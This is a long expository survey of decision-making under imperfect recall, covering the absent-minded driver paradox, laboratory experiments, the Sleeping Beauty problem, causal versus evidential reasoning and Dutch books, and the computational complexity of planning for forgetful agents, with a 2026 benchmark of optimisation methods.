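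Aumann and colleagues called control over the action at a future exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it would be just as mysterious if a change of mind now told the driver nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. They also stress the case in which the driver can't randomise, which Aumann and colleagues thought uninteresting. If he always continues, exiting once looks better (2 against 1), and if he always exits, continuing once looks better (4 against 0). Neither pure strategy passes this test of changing a single action, so the test gives him no guidance, although it is obvious at the bar that he should continue.

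To show that the driver's temptation to revise is real, Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that he runs a program at each exit to compute the rational strategy. He then types Y to follow the result, or N to erase the program and continue with some other fixed probability from then on. A rational driver should presumably type Y. But if the program recommends continuing with probability 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, he will calculate an expected payoff of 1.6 for Y and 1.8 for N, provided he assumes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. Only a program that recommends 4/9 never gives him a reason to type N, and Piccione and Rubinstein concede that it is easy to devise a test that this program fails.

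The assumption about the earlier exit is the weak point. A driver who is inclined to type N will do so at the first exit, and he won't see the question again. On 900 trips he would then take the first exit 600 times, get home 200 times and reach the motel 100 times, for an average payoff of 1 instead of 4/3. The revision seemed to gain 0.2 because he gave 40% of the weight to being at the second exit, but he gets there that often only if he hasn't revised at the first. This seems to me a good reason to side with the critics on what the driver should do. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the ex ante optimal strategy "obviously the normative rule", though they say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox. The critics agree on what the driver should do, but they disagree about why he should accept that answer at the exit.

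The agreement also depends on how the tree represents knowledge. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the requirement that information sets divide the decision points into separate groups, and constructs a case in which the best plan fails Aumann and colleagues' test.

### Laboratory tests with people

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought that standard experimental methods could not make people absentminded, so they tested Gilboa's version. Two people acted as one driver and received the same payoff. Each chose whether to exit without knowing which exit was theirs. When the experimenters kept rematching people at random, behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both exit with probability 1/3. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, recount that when the same two people played together repeatedly, they learned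 to have one exit and the other continue. The experiment supports Gilboa's analysis of his own game, but it did not involve any actual forgetting.

Deck and Sarangi made people forget by distracting them. They gave handheld computers to 54 students, often in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 five-second periods, a student had to match a letter and decide whether to exit or stay on the road shown on a small map. Each of 15 maps appeared twice, and the student's two answers applied to its first and second exits. The distraction worked. In a later memory test, the students correctly recognised an average of 7.53 of 14 maps, when guessing would have given 7.

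One map had payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, which are the driver's payoffs with 1 added to each. On this map, 65% of the students left at the first exit, about twice the 33% that the best plan calls for. Afterwards, the students made a single choice that applied to both exits of the same map. 54% of the students had left at the first exit earlier but now chose to stay.

This comparison is limited evidence. As Levati and colleagues note, a single choice for both exits doesn't allow independent draws, so the students had different options when planning and when acting. Another of Deck and Sarangi's maps suggests that something else also affected the students' choices. Its payoffs were 2, 5 and 4, so a student should stay both when planning and when acting, yet 64% left at the first exit.

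Levati and colleagues removed the time limit and let people choose probabilities. Their 144 students in Jena filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it. In the planning stage, students filled one urn for both exits. In the action stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, and students filled an urn each time. For half of the students, the first urn applied to the first exit and the second urn to the second. For the others, the computer assigned the two urns to the exits at random, so even a student who remembered everything could not tell which exit a choice was for. Half of each group also had to guess which exit they were at.

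On the map with the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, the average probabilities of continuing were:

| Urns assigned to exits | Asked to guess the exit? | Planning stage | Action stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| in order | yes | 78% | 44% |
| in order | no | 77% | 53% |
| at random | yes | 74% | 69% |
| at random | no | 80% | 76% |

The drop to 44% matches the time-consistent probability of 4/9, but this is probably a coincidence, given the results in the other three groups. When the urns applied in order, students could also reason that a map late in the session was more likely to be a repeat, and they did continue less often as the session went on. Random assignment removed that clue and most of the drop on this map. But across all ten maps of this type, students in all four groups still continued less often in the action stage than they had planned. The probability of continuing was on average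 85% of the planned probability with random assignment and 69% with assignment in order.

I doubt the students made Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation. On the driver's map with random assignment, those who guessed they were at the first exit continued with probability 75%, and those who guessed they were at the second continued with probability 59%, although each guess was no better than a coin toss. Levati and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. That would also explain why they exit too often, since exiting is the right choice for anyone at the second exit.

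### Choosing a policy instead of an act

In the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai (2009) asks why Aumann and colleagues needed a special theory for decisions on the road. The driver could remember the best plan, or work it out again at each exit, and follow it. This is what updateless decision theory recommends. An agent that follows this theory chooses a policy, a rule that fixes its response to every input it might receive. It ranks policies by their expected payoff as judged from the start, rather than ranking single acts by what it believes when it acts.

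Wei Dai writes the driver's problem as a short program that calls the same decision procedure at both exits, with a fresh random input each time. The procedure calculates that returning "exit" for a third of the possible inputs maximizes the average payoff for the whole program. The driver is choosing the output of a procedure that runs at both exits, so the question of whether he controls the other exit doesn't arise.

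The policy approach has two advantages over the test of Aumann and colleagues. It gives a driver without a coin an answer, which is to continue, and it selects the best plan when several pass their test. In the forgotten-branch example, it selects the plan worth 3 over the one worth 2.5. An agent in branch one then has to accept a payoff of 2 while knowing that 3 is available in that branch. But it could get the 3 only if its later self also knew the branch, which makes the 2 easier to accept.

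Wei Dai suggests that the approach may have seemed too alien to economists thinking about humans, whereas an AI could modify itself to use any decision theory. The approach also leaves out the probability of being at the first exit, which most people would expect to matter. One commenter on the post tried to put this probability back by letting *α* change with *p*, which gives an expected payoff of (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*) at an exit. This is highest at about *p* = 0.53, which is again the wrong plan. The commenter explained that the formula counts twice any trip that reaches both exits, although the driver receives the payoff only once.

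The value of the trip seems to change on the road. In the bar the driver expects 4/3, but at an exit he expects 8/5 from the same plan. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, treat such shifts as separate from the choice of action. In their account, an absentminded person's probabilities can change without any news, and the planned action can still be the best one. Wei Dai was less willing to separate the two, and wanted a general method that both leads to the right decisions and explains what the driver should believe.

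## What a forgetful agent should believe about where it is

An agent that can't tell several decision points apart can still estimate how likely it is to be at each one. It can usually do this with Bayes' rule, by ruling out the courses of events that conflict with what it knows and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. This method works for most forgetful agents but not for absentminded ones, because a single course of events can take them through the same information set twice. They also have to decide whether to count that course once or twice.

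### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers know this question as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga presented in 2000. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) notes that Zuboff's 1990 version may be the first. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, make her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but she can't tell which day it is when she wakes. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

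"Thirders" answer 1/3 because, if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only about a third of all awakenings would follow heads. Elga also gave an argument that doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, so she should then give heads a probability of 1/2. Monday with heads and Monday with tails must therefore be equally likely. Monday with tails and Tuesday with tails must also be equally likely, because she can't tell them apart. All three possibilities are then equally likely, and only one includes heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

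"Halfers" answer ½. Beauty gave heads a probability of ½ on Sunday, and she knew she would wake at least once, so waking up teaches her nothing about the coin. Halfers disagree about what she should think if someone then tells her it is Monday. David Lewis accepted that her probability for heads should rise to 2/3, because she can now rule out one of the two tails awakenings. "Double halfers" keep it at ½ even after she learns the day.

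### Two rules for any decision tree

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues state the thirder and double-halfer answers as rules for any decision tree. Suppose the agent follows strategy *b* and finds itself at information set *X*. Let *p*(*h* | *b*) be the probability of reaching point *h* under *b*.

Generalised thirding weights each point by its expected number of visits:

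*P*(*h* | *X*) = *p*(*h* | *b*) / Σ *p*(*h′* | *b*), summed over all points *h′* in *X*.

The sum is the expected number of visits to *X*, which can be more than 1 if the agent is absentminded. Beauty's three possible awakenings each have probability ½, so each gets ½ ÷ 1½ = ⅓.

Generalised double halving keeps the relative probabilities of whole courses of events. For an ending *z* whose path passes through *X*,

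*P*(*z* | *X*) = *p*(*z* | *b*) / (probability of reaching *X* at least once).

If the path to *z* visits *X* several times, the agent divides this probability equally among the visits. Beauty wakes at least once whichever way the coin lands, so the probability of heads stays at ½ and each of the two tails awakenings has probability ¼.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already defined both rules, under the names "consistent" and "Z-consistent" beliefs. They used the first for the driver but also found the second reasonable, and took no firm view on which is right. The two rules differ only for absentminded agents, and for all others both are the same as Bayes' rule.

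### The forgetful passenger

Aumann and colleagues use the example of a passenger in a car to show how a probability can change without new information. The road ahead has two intersections. At each one, the car leaves the road with probability ½, and the passenger has no control over this. He can't tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. At the start, he assigns a probability of ¼ to reaching the end of the road.

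The car always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability ½. At an intersection, a thirder therefore believes with probability ⅔ that it is the first. His probability of reaching the end rises from ¼ at the start to ⅔·¼ + ⅓·½ = ⅓, although he has learned nothing, since he was certain from the start that he would come to an intersection.

Suppose someone offers him a ticket for $30, at the start and at every intersection, which pays $100 if the car reaches the end. If he buys it at the start, he loses $5 on average. At an intersection, he values it at $33⅓ and buys it. He shouldn't buy it at the start, even if he knows he will want it later, because the number of tickets he buys at intersections depends on how far the car goes. If the car leaves at the first intersection (probability ½), he has bought one ticket and loses $30. If it leaves at the second (¼), he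 loses $60. If it reaches the end (¼), he has two winning tickets and gains $140. On average he gains $5. The ticket is still a bad buy at the first intersection, but the one at the second is worth $50, because the car then has a ½ chance of reaching the end.

Under double halving, the passenger's probability of reaching the end would stay at ¼. This apparent advantage doesn't extend to every kind of forgetting. Aumann and colleagues give a second example, without absentmindedness, in which a probability starts at ⅓ and is certain to become ½. For instance, suppose a car takes one of three equally likely routes. One passes a church, one passes a mill, and the third passes the church and then the mill. The passenger forgets each landmark once it is out of sight. If he sees the church, he can rule out only the second route, and if he sees the mill, only the first. Either way, his probability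 for the third route rises to ½ under both rules.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) discusses a variant called Technicolor Beauty, which causes similar trouble for double halving. Each time Beauty wakes, she sees a piece of paper, which is red on one day and blue on the other. A second fair coin determines which colour comes first. If she sees red, three equally likely combinations of the coins remain: heads with red first, tails with red first, and tails with blue first. She sees red only once in each of them, so double halving now gives heads a probability of ⅓. The same reasoning applies to blue, so seeing either colour changes a double halfer's answer from ½ to ⅓, even though the colour has nothing to do with the first coin. The philosopher Briggs counted this instability against halving. Conitzer describes a reply by Pittard,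 who proposes a different rule for halfers that keeps the answer at ½.

### Causal and evidential reasoning

To decide what to do, the agent also needs a view on how its present choice bears on its choices at other visits to the same information set. There are two standard views:

- **Causal decision theory (CDT).** The agent considers only what its present action causes. It treats its actions at all other visits as fixed, including other visits to the same information set.
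- **Evidential decision theory (EDT).** The agent treats its present action as evidence of what it does whenever it is in the same situation. It therefore calculates as if a change of action applied to every visit to the information set, past and future.

Either theory can go with either belief rule, making four combinations. Two bets show that two of these combinations can lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone offers Beauty the same bet each time she wakes. Bet A pays her 1.1 if this is her only awakening and costs her 1 at each awakening if there are two. Piccione and Rubinstein used these stakes to show that Z-consistent beliefs expose an agent to a kind of "money pump". Bet B has the same losses but pays her 3 if there is only one awakening.

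Judged on Sunday, accepting bet A whenever it comes up is worth ½·1.1 − ½·2 = −0.45. Accepting bet B is worth ½·3 − ½·2 = 0.5. Beauty should therefore refuse A and accept B. When she wakes, the four combinations lead to these calculations:

| Beliefs | Decision theory | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | causal | ⅓·1.1 − ⅔·1 = −0.30, refuse | ⅓·3 − ⅔·1 = 0.33, accept |
| Double halving | evidential | ½·1.1 − ½·2 = −0.45, refuse | ½·3 − ½·2 = 0.50, accept |
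| Double halving | causal | ½·1.1 − ½·1 = 0.05, **accept** | ½·3 − ½·1 = 1.00, accept |
| Thirding | evidential | ⅓·1.1 − ⅔·2 = −0.97, refuse | ⅓·3 − ⅔·2 = −0.33, **refuse** |

Beauty bets twice after tails, so she has to count the tails loss twice. A thirder does this by giving tails twice the probability of heads, and an evidential reasoner does it by doubling the loss. Suppose each bet loses 1 after tails. The bet is then worth taking if it pays more than 2 after heads. An evidential thirder makes both adjustments, so she counts the loss four times and takes the bet only if it pays more than 4. A causal halfer makes neither and takes it whenever it pays more than 1. The commenter on Wei Dai's post who arrived at the wrong plan for the driver had combined thirding with evidential reasoning.

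### Sure losses

Bet A is a bad bet, but a causal halfer who takes it can still win. Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against her, a set of bets that she accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. As Conitzer explains, a bookmaker first sells her a bet on Sunday that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he sells her another that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. She considers each bet fair, and at a slightly better price she would want to buy it. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 on the first bet and gains 10 on the second. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and then loses 10 twice. Either way she loses 5 overall. An evidential halfer declines the second bet because she sees that buying it at every waking would lose her 20 after tails and gain her only 10 after heads.

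Briggs proved in 2010 that causal thirders and evidential halfers are both immune to Dutch books, in the original problem and in many variants. Suppose that in case *W* Beauty wakes *N* times and a bet gains her *x* each time. Both accept the bet exactly when

Σ *P*(*W*) · *N* · *x* > 0, summed over all cases *W*,

where *P*(*W*) is the probability of *W* according to a halfer. The thirder gets the factor *N* from her beliefs, and the evidential halfer gets it from her decision theory. The sum is also the value of the bet as judged on Sunday.

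The apparent Dutch book against thirders requires a bookmaker who knows what day it is. On Sunday he sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads, and on Monday he sells her one that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. She again loses 5 whatever happens. But if she knows that he offers the second bet only on Monday, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, so she goes back to ½ and refuses. If he sleeps and forgets as she does, he will sell her the second bet twice when the coin lands tails, and in that case she will gain 5.

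Conitzer found that Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes. Without this assumption, evidential reasoning can lead to a sure loss under either belief rule. In his example, Beauty always wakes on both days. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black, and another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if Tuesday's room isn't grey.

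Suppose she wakes in a white room. Thirders and halfers agree that Tuesday's room is grey with probability ⅓. A causal reasoner expects the second bet to return ⅔·33 = 22, so she refuses to pay 24. An evidential reasoner thinks the colour doesn't affect her choice, so if she buys now, she would also buy in a black room. She expects to gain 9 twice with probability ⅔ and lose 24 once with probability ⅓, for an average gain of 4, so she buys. Together with the first bet, she then loses 2 whatever happens. Her mistake is to count only the black rooms that could occur alongside a white one. Buying in a black room loses money only when the other room is grey, and she leaves that case out because she is in a white room.

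She can avoid the loss by treating her choice as evidence only about other visits to the same information set, here other awakenings in white rooms. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well. He also shows that two psychological twins who wake in separate rooms and share a bank account can suffer the same loss, although neither forgets anything. The example therefore seems to be more of an objection to evidential decision theory in general than to its use by forgetful agents. Tewolde and colleagues build the restriction to a single information set into their definition of evidential reasoning.

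### Plans that the agent would keep

Each of Beauty's bets pays out separately, but in other problems the payoff of an action depends on what the agent does at other visits. The agent then has to coordinate with itself, and it may find several plans that it has no reason to deviate from, some of which may be poor.

A strategy is a CDT equilibrium if the agent would not change its present choice, given that all its other choices, including those at the same information set, stay the same. The agent uses generalised thirding to assign probabilities to the points where it might be. This is the same test as Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach.

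An EDT equilibrium is a strategy the agent would not change at an information set if the change applied every time that set is reached. Here the agent uses generalised double halving. Its actions at an information set can't affect whether it gets there in the first place, so its expected payoff as judged from within differs from the one judged at the start only by a constant factor and a constant term. The condition is therefore simply

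*U*(*b*) ≥ *U*(*b* with *β* in place of the old behaviour at *X*)

for every information set *X* that the agent may reach and every way *β* of choosing there. The agent has to consider random choices too. The patient who always takes a tablet gains nothing by always leaving it, but she does gain by tossing a coin each time.

Suppose an absentminded agent faces the same choice between *a* and *b* twice. It gets 1 for choosing *a* both times, 2 for choosing *b* both times, and 0 otherwise. "Always *a*" is a CDT equilibrium, because switching to *b* only once would reduce the payoff to 0. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because switching both times would raise the payoff to 2. Another CDT equilibrium is even worse. If the agent chooses *b* with probability ⅓ each time, then *a* has an expected payoff of ⅔·1 and *b* has the same expected payoff, ⅓·2, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.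 Yet this is the worst plan available, because the expected payoff from choosing *b* with probability *q* each time is (1 − *q*)² + 2*q*², which is lowest at *q* = ⅓.

Oesterheld and Conitzer asked when choices made from within a problem agree with the best plan made beforehand. According to Tewolde and colleagues, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that every ex ante optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium and that every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. The first result holds because an optimal plan is at least as good as every other plan, including those that differ from it at only one information set.

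The second half follows from Piccione and Rubinstein's argument that every optimal plan passes their modified multiself test. If switching to another action at a single visit would help on average, then switching with a small enough probability at every visit would also help. The agent would switch more than once too rarely to cancel the gain. So a plan that is not a CDT equilibrium is not an EDT equilibrium.

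An EDT equilibrium can also be worse than the best plan if the agent has more than one information set. The man with the forgotten password has the same payoffs as the agent choosing between *a* and *b*, with L in place of *a* and R in place of *b*. But he knows which step he is at, so each step is a separate information set. If he plans to type L both times, changing either step alone leads to a mismatch. He therefore keeps this plan, which is worth 1, even if typing R twice is worth a million. *Imperfect-Recall Games* contains a similar example and notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large. If an agent has only one information set, every EDT equilibrium is optimal. Without absentmindedness, EDT and CDT equilibria are the same.

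These results carry over to an agent that has no memory and repeatedly acts on its current observation alone. All the situations in which it observes the same thing form one information set. If the expected number of steps is finite, the best policy uses only actions that a causal thirder would approve at each observation. But a causal thirder may also approve of a bad policy. Suppose the driver got 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving to the end. If he plans always to exit, continuing once would only take him to the second exit, where he would get 0. He therefore keeps to his plan and gets 1, although always continuing would get him 2.

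*Imperfect-Recall Games* recommends measuring the value of a change in action from the start of a run rather than from the situation where the agent acts. Suppose an agent reaches a situation only once in a thousand runs, and a different action there would raise its payoff by 1. The change is worth 1 measured from that situation and 0.001 measured from the start. Both viewpoints rank the agent's options in the same order, so the choice between them matters mainly when a nearly optimal plan is good enough. Tewolde and colleagues argue that a human may care most about the present self, but that a team or an AI agent should care about the expected result of the whole run. Measuring from the start also removes the need to say what the agent should believe in a situation that its own plan makes impossible.

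### The remaining disagreement

Thirders who follow causal decision theory and halfers who follow evidential decision theory both bet successfully, and they accept the same bets, so betting can't easily settle what Beauty should believe. But someone convinced of one of these decision theories has a reason to adopt the belief paired with it.

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, looks for a firmer link between payoffs and beliefs. He proves that a causal thirder always gets the highest expected payoff in "additive" problems, where Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes or what she knows, and each action adds its own amount to the total. A causal halfer sometimes gets less in these problems. But he warns against concluding that thirders have the right beliefs, because in other problems correct beliefs can lead to lower payoffs.

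In his example, Beauty wakes on three days and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice, and $100 if three times. There is no coin, so thirders and halfers agree that each day has probability ⅓. Suppose Beauty reasons causally and is sure that she presses the same button on both other days. Pressing Right today raises her total from $200 to $300 if that button is Left, and from nothing to $100 if it is Right. So she always presses Right and gets $100, when always pressing Left would have given her $200.

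Conitzer then adds a coin. With probability 99% the payoffs stay the same, and with probability 1% she instead gets $100 for each press of Left. A Beauty with correct beliefs still presses Right, while one who has mistakenly swapped the two probabilities presses Left and earns about twice as much. Part of the problem is Beauty's certainty that her other two choices match. Without the coin, pressing Right with a probability of about 15% each day is a CDT equilibrium and earns her about $221 on average.

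The answer to Elga's question may also depend on what a stated probability is used for. If someone scores Beauty's forecast every time she wakes and adds up the scores, she does best on average by saying ⅓, but if she gets one score per experiment, she does best by saying ½. Halfers and thirders can accept both results, so the results don't settle what she should believe when no one scores her forecasts.

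Philosophers are still looking for arguments that favour one side. Abramowitz objects to the assumption that Beauty should maximize the expected value of her bets. If she instead bets in the way that is best for her long-run wealth, her best strategy is the same beforehand and on waking. Betting this way protects thirders from Dutch books, but not halfers.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) applies beliefs about one's location to Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a smaller, certain sum. A causal reasoner normally takes both, since its choice can't change what is already in the box. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't rule out that it is the simulation. Its choice might then cause the predictor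 to fill the box, so even a causal reasoner may have reason to leave the smaller sum.

Other arguments don't involve decisions. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams and, while dreaming, gives heads a probability of ½. When the researchers wake her, she learns that they have woken her today, which is more likely after tails, so her probability for heads falls below ½. This argument uses only principles that followers of Lewis accept. Adding two assumptions about what she believes in her dreams makes the probability exactly ⅓. Ackermans was replying partly to Schwarz, who published a new defence of Lewis's position in 2025.

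## How hard it is to find a good plan for a forgetful agent

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand. Larger problems need a computer, and forgetting makes them much harder because a single choice has to suit several situations.

### Expected payoff as a polynomial

Suppose the absent-minded driver's highway has three exits. The first two are worth 0, the third leads home and is worth 10, and driving past all three is worth 1. He continues with probability *c* at each exit and leaves with probability *e* = 1 − *c*. He then gets home with probability *c*·*c*·*e* and drives to the end with probability *c*·*c*·*c*, so his expected payoff is

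*U* = 10*c*²*e* + *c*³ = 10*c*² − 9*c*³.

This is highest at *c* = 20/27, where it is about 1.83. The best pure plan, always continuing, is worth 1.

Any decision tree gives a polynomial in this way, because the probability of each ending is a product of chance and action probabilities. Squares and higher powers appear only when the agent is absentminded.

The reverse also holds. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, give a short recipe that turns any polynomial into a forgetful agent's problem. Take 3*x*² + 5*xy* − 8*y*² − 1, where *x* and *y* lie between 0 and 1. The agent has one information set for *x* and one for *y*, and can go left or right at each. Chance first picks one of the four terms, each with probability ¼:

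- For 3*x*², the agent visits the *x* set twice and gets 12 if it goes left both times.
- For 5*xy*, it visits each set once and gets 20 if it goes left both times.
- For −8*y*², it visits the *y* set twice and gets −32 if it goes left both times.
- For −1, the problem ends at once with −4.

Going right at any point ends the problem with a payoff of 0. Each of the other payoffs is four times the coefficient, which cancels the ¼, so if the agent goes left with probability *x* at the *x* set and *y* at the *y* set, its expected payoff equals the polynomial. The best plan is to always go left at the *x* set and to go left with probability 5/16 at the *y* set, for an expected payoff of about 2.78.

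Finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is therefore the same task as maximizing a polynomial whose variables are probabilities.

### Why perfect recall makes planning easier

An agent acting alone with perfect recall can plan by working backwards. It finds the best action at each of its last decisions, replaces each decision with the payoff from that action, and moves one step back. This takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of points in the tree. *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992) gives a polynomial-time method even for games between two opponents with perfect recall.

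The traveller's polynomial shows what memory changes. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ again be her probabilities of waiting after each message. If she remembered the message, she could pick platform 1 with a different probability in each case, *s*₁ or *s*₂. Her expected payoff would be

[2*w*₁*s*₁ + (1 − *w*₁)] + [2*w*₂(1 − *s*₂) + (1 − *w*₂)].

The two brackets share no variables, so she can maximize each one separately and get 2 + 2 = 4. If she forgets the message, *s*₁ and *s*₂ have to be the same number. Raising that number increases the first bracket and decreases the second, so she has to maximize them together.

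Gimbert and colleagues show that the payoff polynomials of agents with perfect recall are exactly those that keep splitting into separate parts like this, and that a computer can quickly check whether a polynomial splits this way. The payoffs in a forgetful agent's tree sometimes produce such a polynomial. The problem is then easy, because an equivalent problem with perfect recall has the same solution.

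### How hard the general problem is

Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for this problem would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

For example, suppose there is a long list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". One condition is picked at random, and the agent is asked about its three variables in turn. The agent sees only the name of the current variable, answers "true" or "false", and then forgets the question. It gets a payoff of 1 as soon as an answer satisfies the condition, and 0 if none does. A pure plan fixes one answer for every variable, and its expected payoff is the share of conditions that those answers satisfy. A plan worth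 1 therefore exists only if some set of answers satisfies the whole list. Deciding whether such a set exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

The agent in this example is never absentminded, so it doesn't need to randomise, but with 100 variables it has about 10³⁰ pure plans to choose from. The problem stays hard even if a slightly worse plan is acceptable. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that, for any fixed amount below ⅛, it is NP-hard to tell problems in which some plan reaches a given payoff from those in which every plan falls short by at least that amount. In the example, answering by coin toss already satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average.

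In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues showed that if the agent is absentminded, the problem is NP-hard even with a single information set and a tree only three moves deep.

Absentmindedness also makes the exact problem harder to classify, because the best plan can require irrational probabilities. Suppose the driver with three exits gets 1 for leaving at the second or third exit and 0 otherwise. If he continues at each exit with probability *c*, his expected payoff is *c* − *c*³, which is highest when *c* is 1/√3. No fraction equals this number, so nobody can check the plan by ordinary arithmetic on fractions. Gimbert and colleagues proved that the exact problem is complete for the existential theory of the reals, the class of problems that amount to deciding whether some real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and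 is as hard as any problem in it.

The proof uses the recipe above to test whether several quadratic equations have a common solution between 0 and 1. It moves everything in each equation to one side, squares the resulting expression, adds up the squares and puts a minus sign in front of the sum. This polynomial is never positive, and it equals 0 only at a common solution. The equations therefore have a common solution in that range if the agent's best plan is worth 0, but not if it is worth less.

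Some forgetful agents are easy to plan for. If an agent forgets only its own actions, like the man with the password, a computer can find its best plan in polynomial time. *Imperfect-Recall Games* collects most of the other results for a single agent:

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best plan with perfect recall | polynomial time |
| Reaching a target payoff without absentmindedness | NP-complete |
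| Reaching a target payoff with absentmindedness, exactly | complete for the existential theory of the reals |
| The same, allowing a tiny error | NP-complete |
| EDT equilibrium, allowing a tiny error | PLS-complete |
| CDT equilibrium, allowing a tiny error | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that always have a solution, because repeated improvement has to stop somewhere. In PLS the improvements are separate steps, and in CLS they are moves through a continuous space. In both classes, reaching a solution this way may take an enormous number of steps.

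### Plans that no small change improves

CDT equilibria, the plans that a causal thirder would keep, are easier to look for because they are the polynomial's first-order optima, also called Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points. At such a point, no small shift in the probabilities raises the payoff, to a first approximation.

The original driver with two exits has a payoff of 4*ce* + *c*². If *c* and *e* are treated as separate variables, its derivative is 4*c* with respect to *e* and 4*e* + 2*c* with respect to *c*. At the best plan, with *c* = 2/3 and *e* = 1/3, both derivatives equal 8/3. The driver reaches an exit 5/3 times per trip on average, and 8/3 divided by 5/3 is 8/5, the value he assigned to exiting and to continuing when he considered changing only his present action. In general, the derivative for an action is the sum, over all visits, of the value of taking the action at that visit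 alone, weighted by how often the visit occurs.

Ordinary hill-climbing methods can therefore search for CDT equilibria. Projected gradient ascent moves the probabilities a small step in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, then adjusts them so that none is negative and they add up to 1. It finds an approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in the inverse of the permitted error, so only very high precision is hard to reach. However, the plan it finds may be far from the best.

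### Regret matching

Regret matching is another way to climb. It became well known through programs that play poker. It keeps a running total, called regret, for each action at each information set, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the value of taking each action once while otherwise following the current plan. These values are the derivatives.
2. Subtract the average value under the current probabilities, and add the result to the action's regret.
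3. Choose each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as 0. If no regret is positive, keep the current probabilities.

In a variant called RM⁺, any total that falls below 0 goes back to 0 immediately. An action that did badly for a long time can then return as soon as it starts doing well. For the driver with two exits, starting from a coin toss, RM⁺ goes as follows:

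| Round | Probability of continuing | Value of exiting once | Value of continuing once | New regrets (exit, continue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.44, 2.74 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 2.62 | 2.69 | 1.40, 2.76 |
| 5 | 0.664 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 1.39, 2.77 |

The first steps are huge, but by the fifth round the plan is very close to the best one. The method doesn't require choosing a step size in advance. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) proved in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that a version of RM⁺ always approaches a first-order optimum, while plain regret matching can take exponentially long.

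### The 2026 benchmark

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on 61 problems, with trees of 86 to about 23 million points. In the first family, the agent searches a network for hidden groups of suitable candidates, such as blood donors. It remembers the suitable people it has found, but privacy rules make it forget everyone else it has checked, so it may check them again. One version is a game of Battleship in which the player forgets every miss. The second family consists of random trees with random payoffs. In the third, someone may test the agent in simulations that it can't tell apart from real use.

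The researchers also ran Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best plan if it finishes. They gave each method four hours on most problems and took the median of 12 random starts for every method except Gurobi. AMSGrad is a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.

| Method | Best payoff of any method | Converged | Average rank for convergence (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 36.1% of problems | 27.9% | 8.00 |
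| Gradient descent | 44.3% | 72.1% | 5.08 |
| AMSGrad | 60.7% | 98.4% | 3.35 |
| Regret matching | 70.5% | 83.6% | 2.80 |
| RM⁺ | 70.5% | 90.2% | 2.70 |

Several methods often tied for the best payoff, so the percentages in that column add up to more than 100. Gurobi didn't finish on trees with more than about 20,000 points, or more than 100,000 in the simulation family. On a search problem with about 1,000 points, it took 84 seconds to find a plan that all the other methods found in under half a second.

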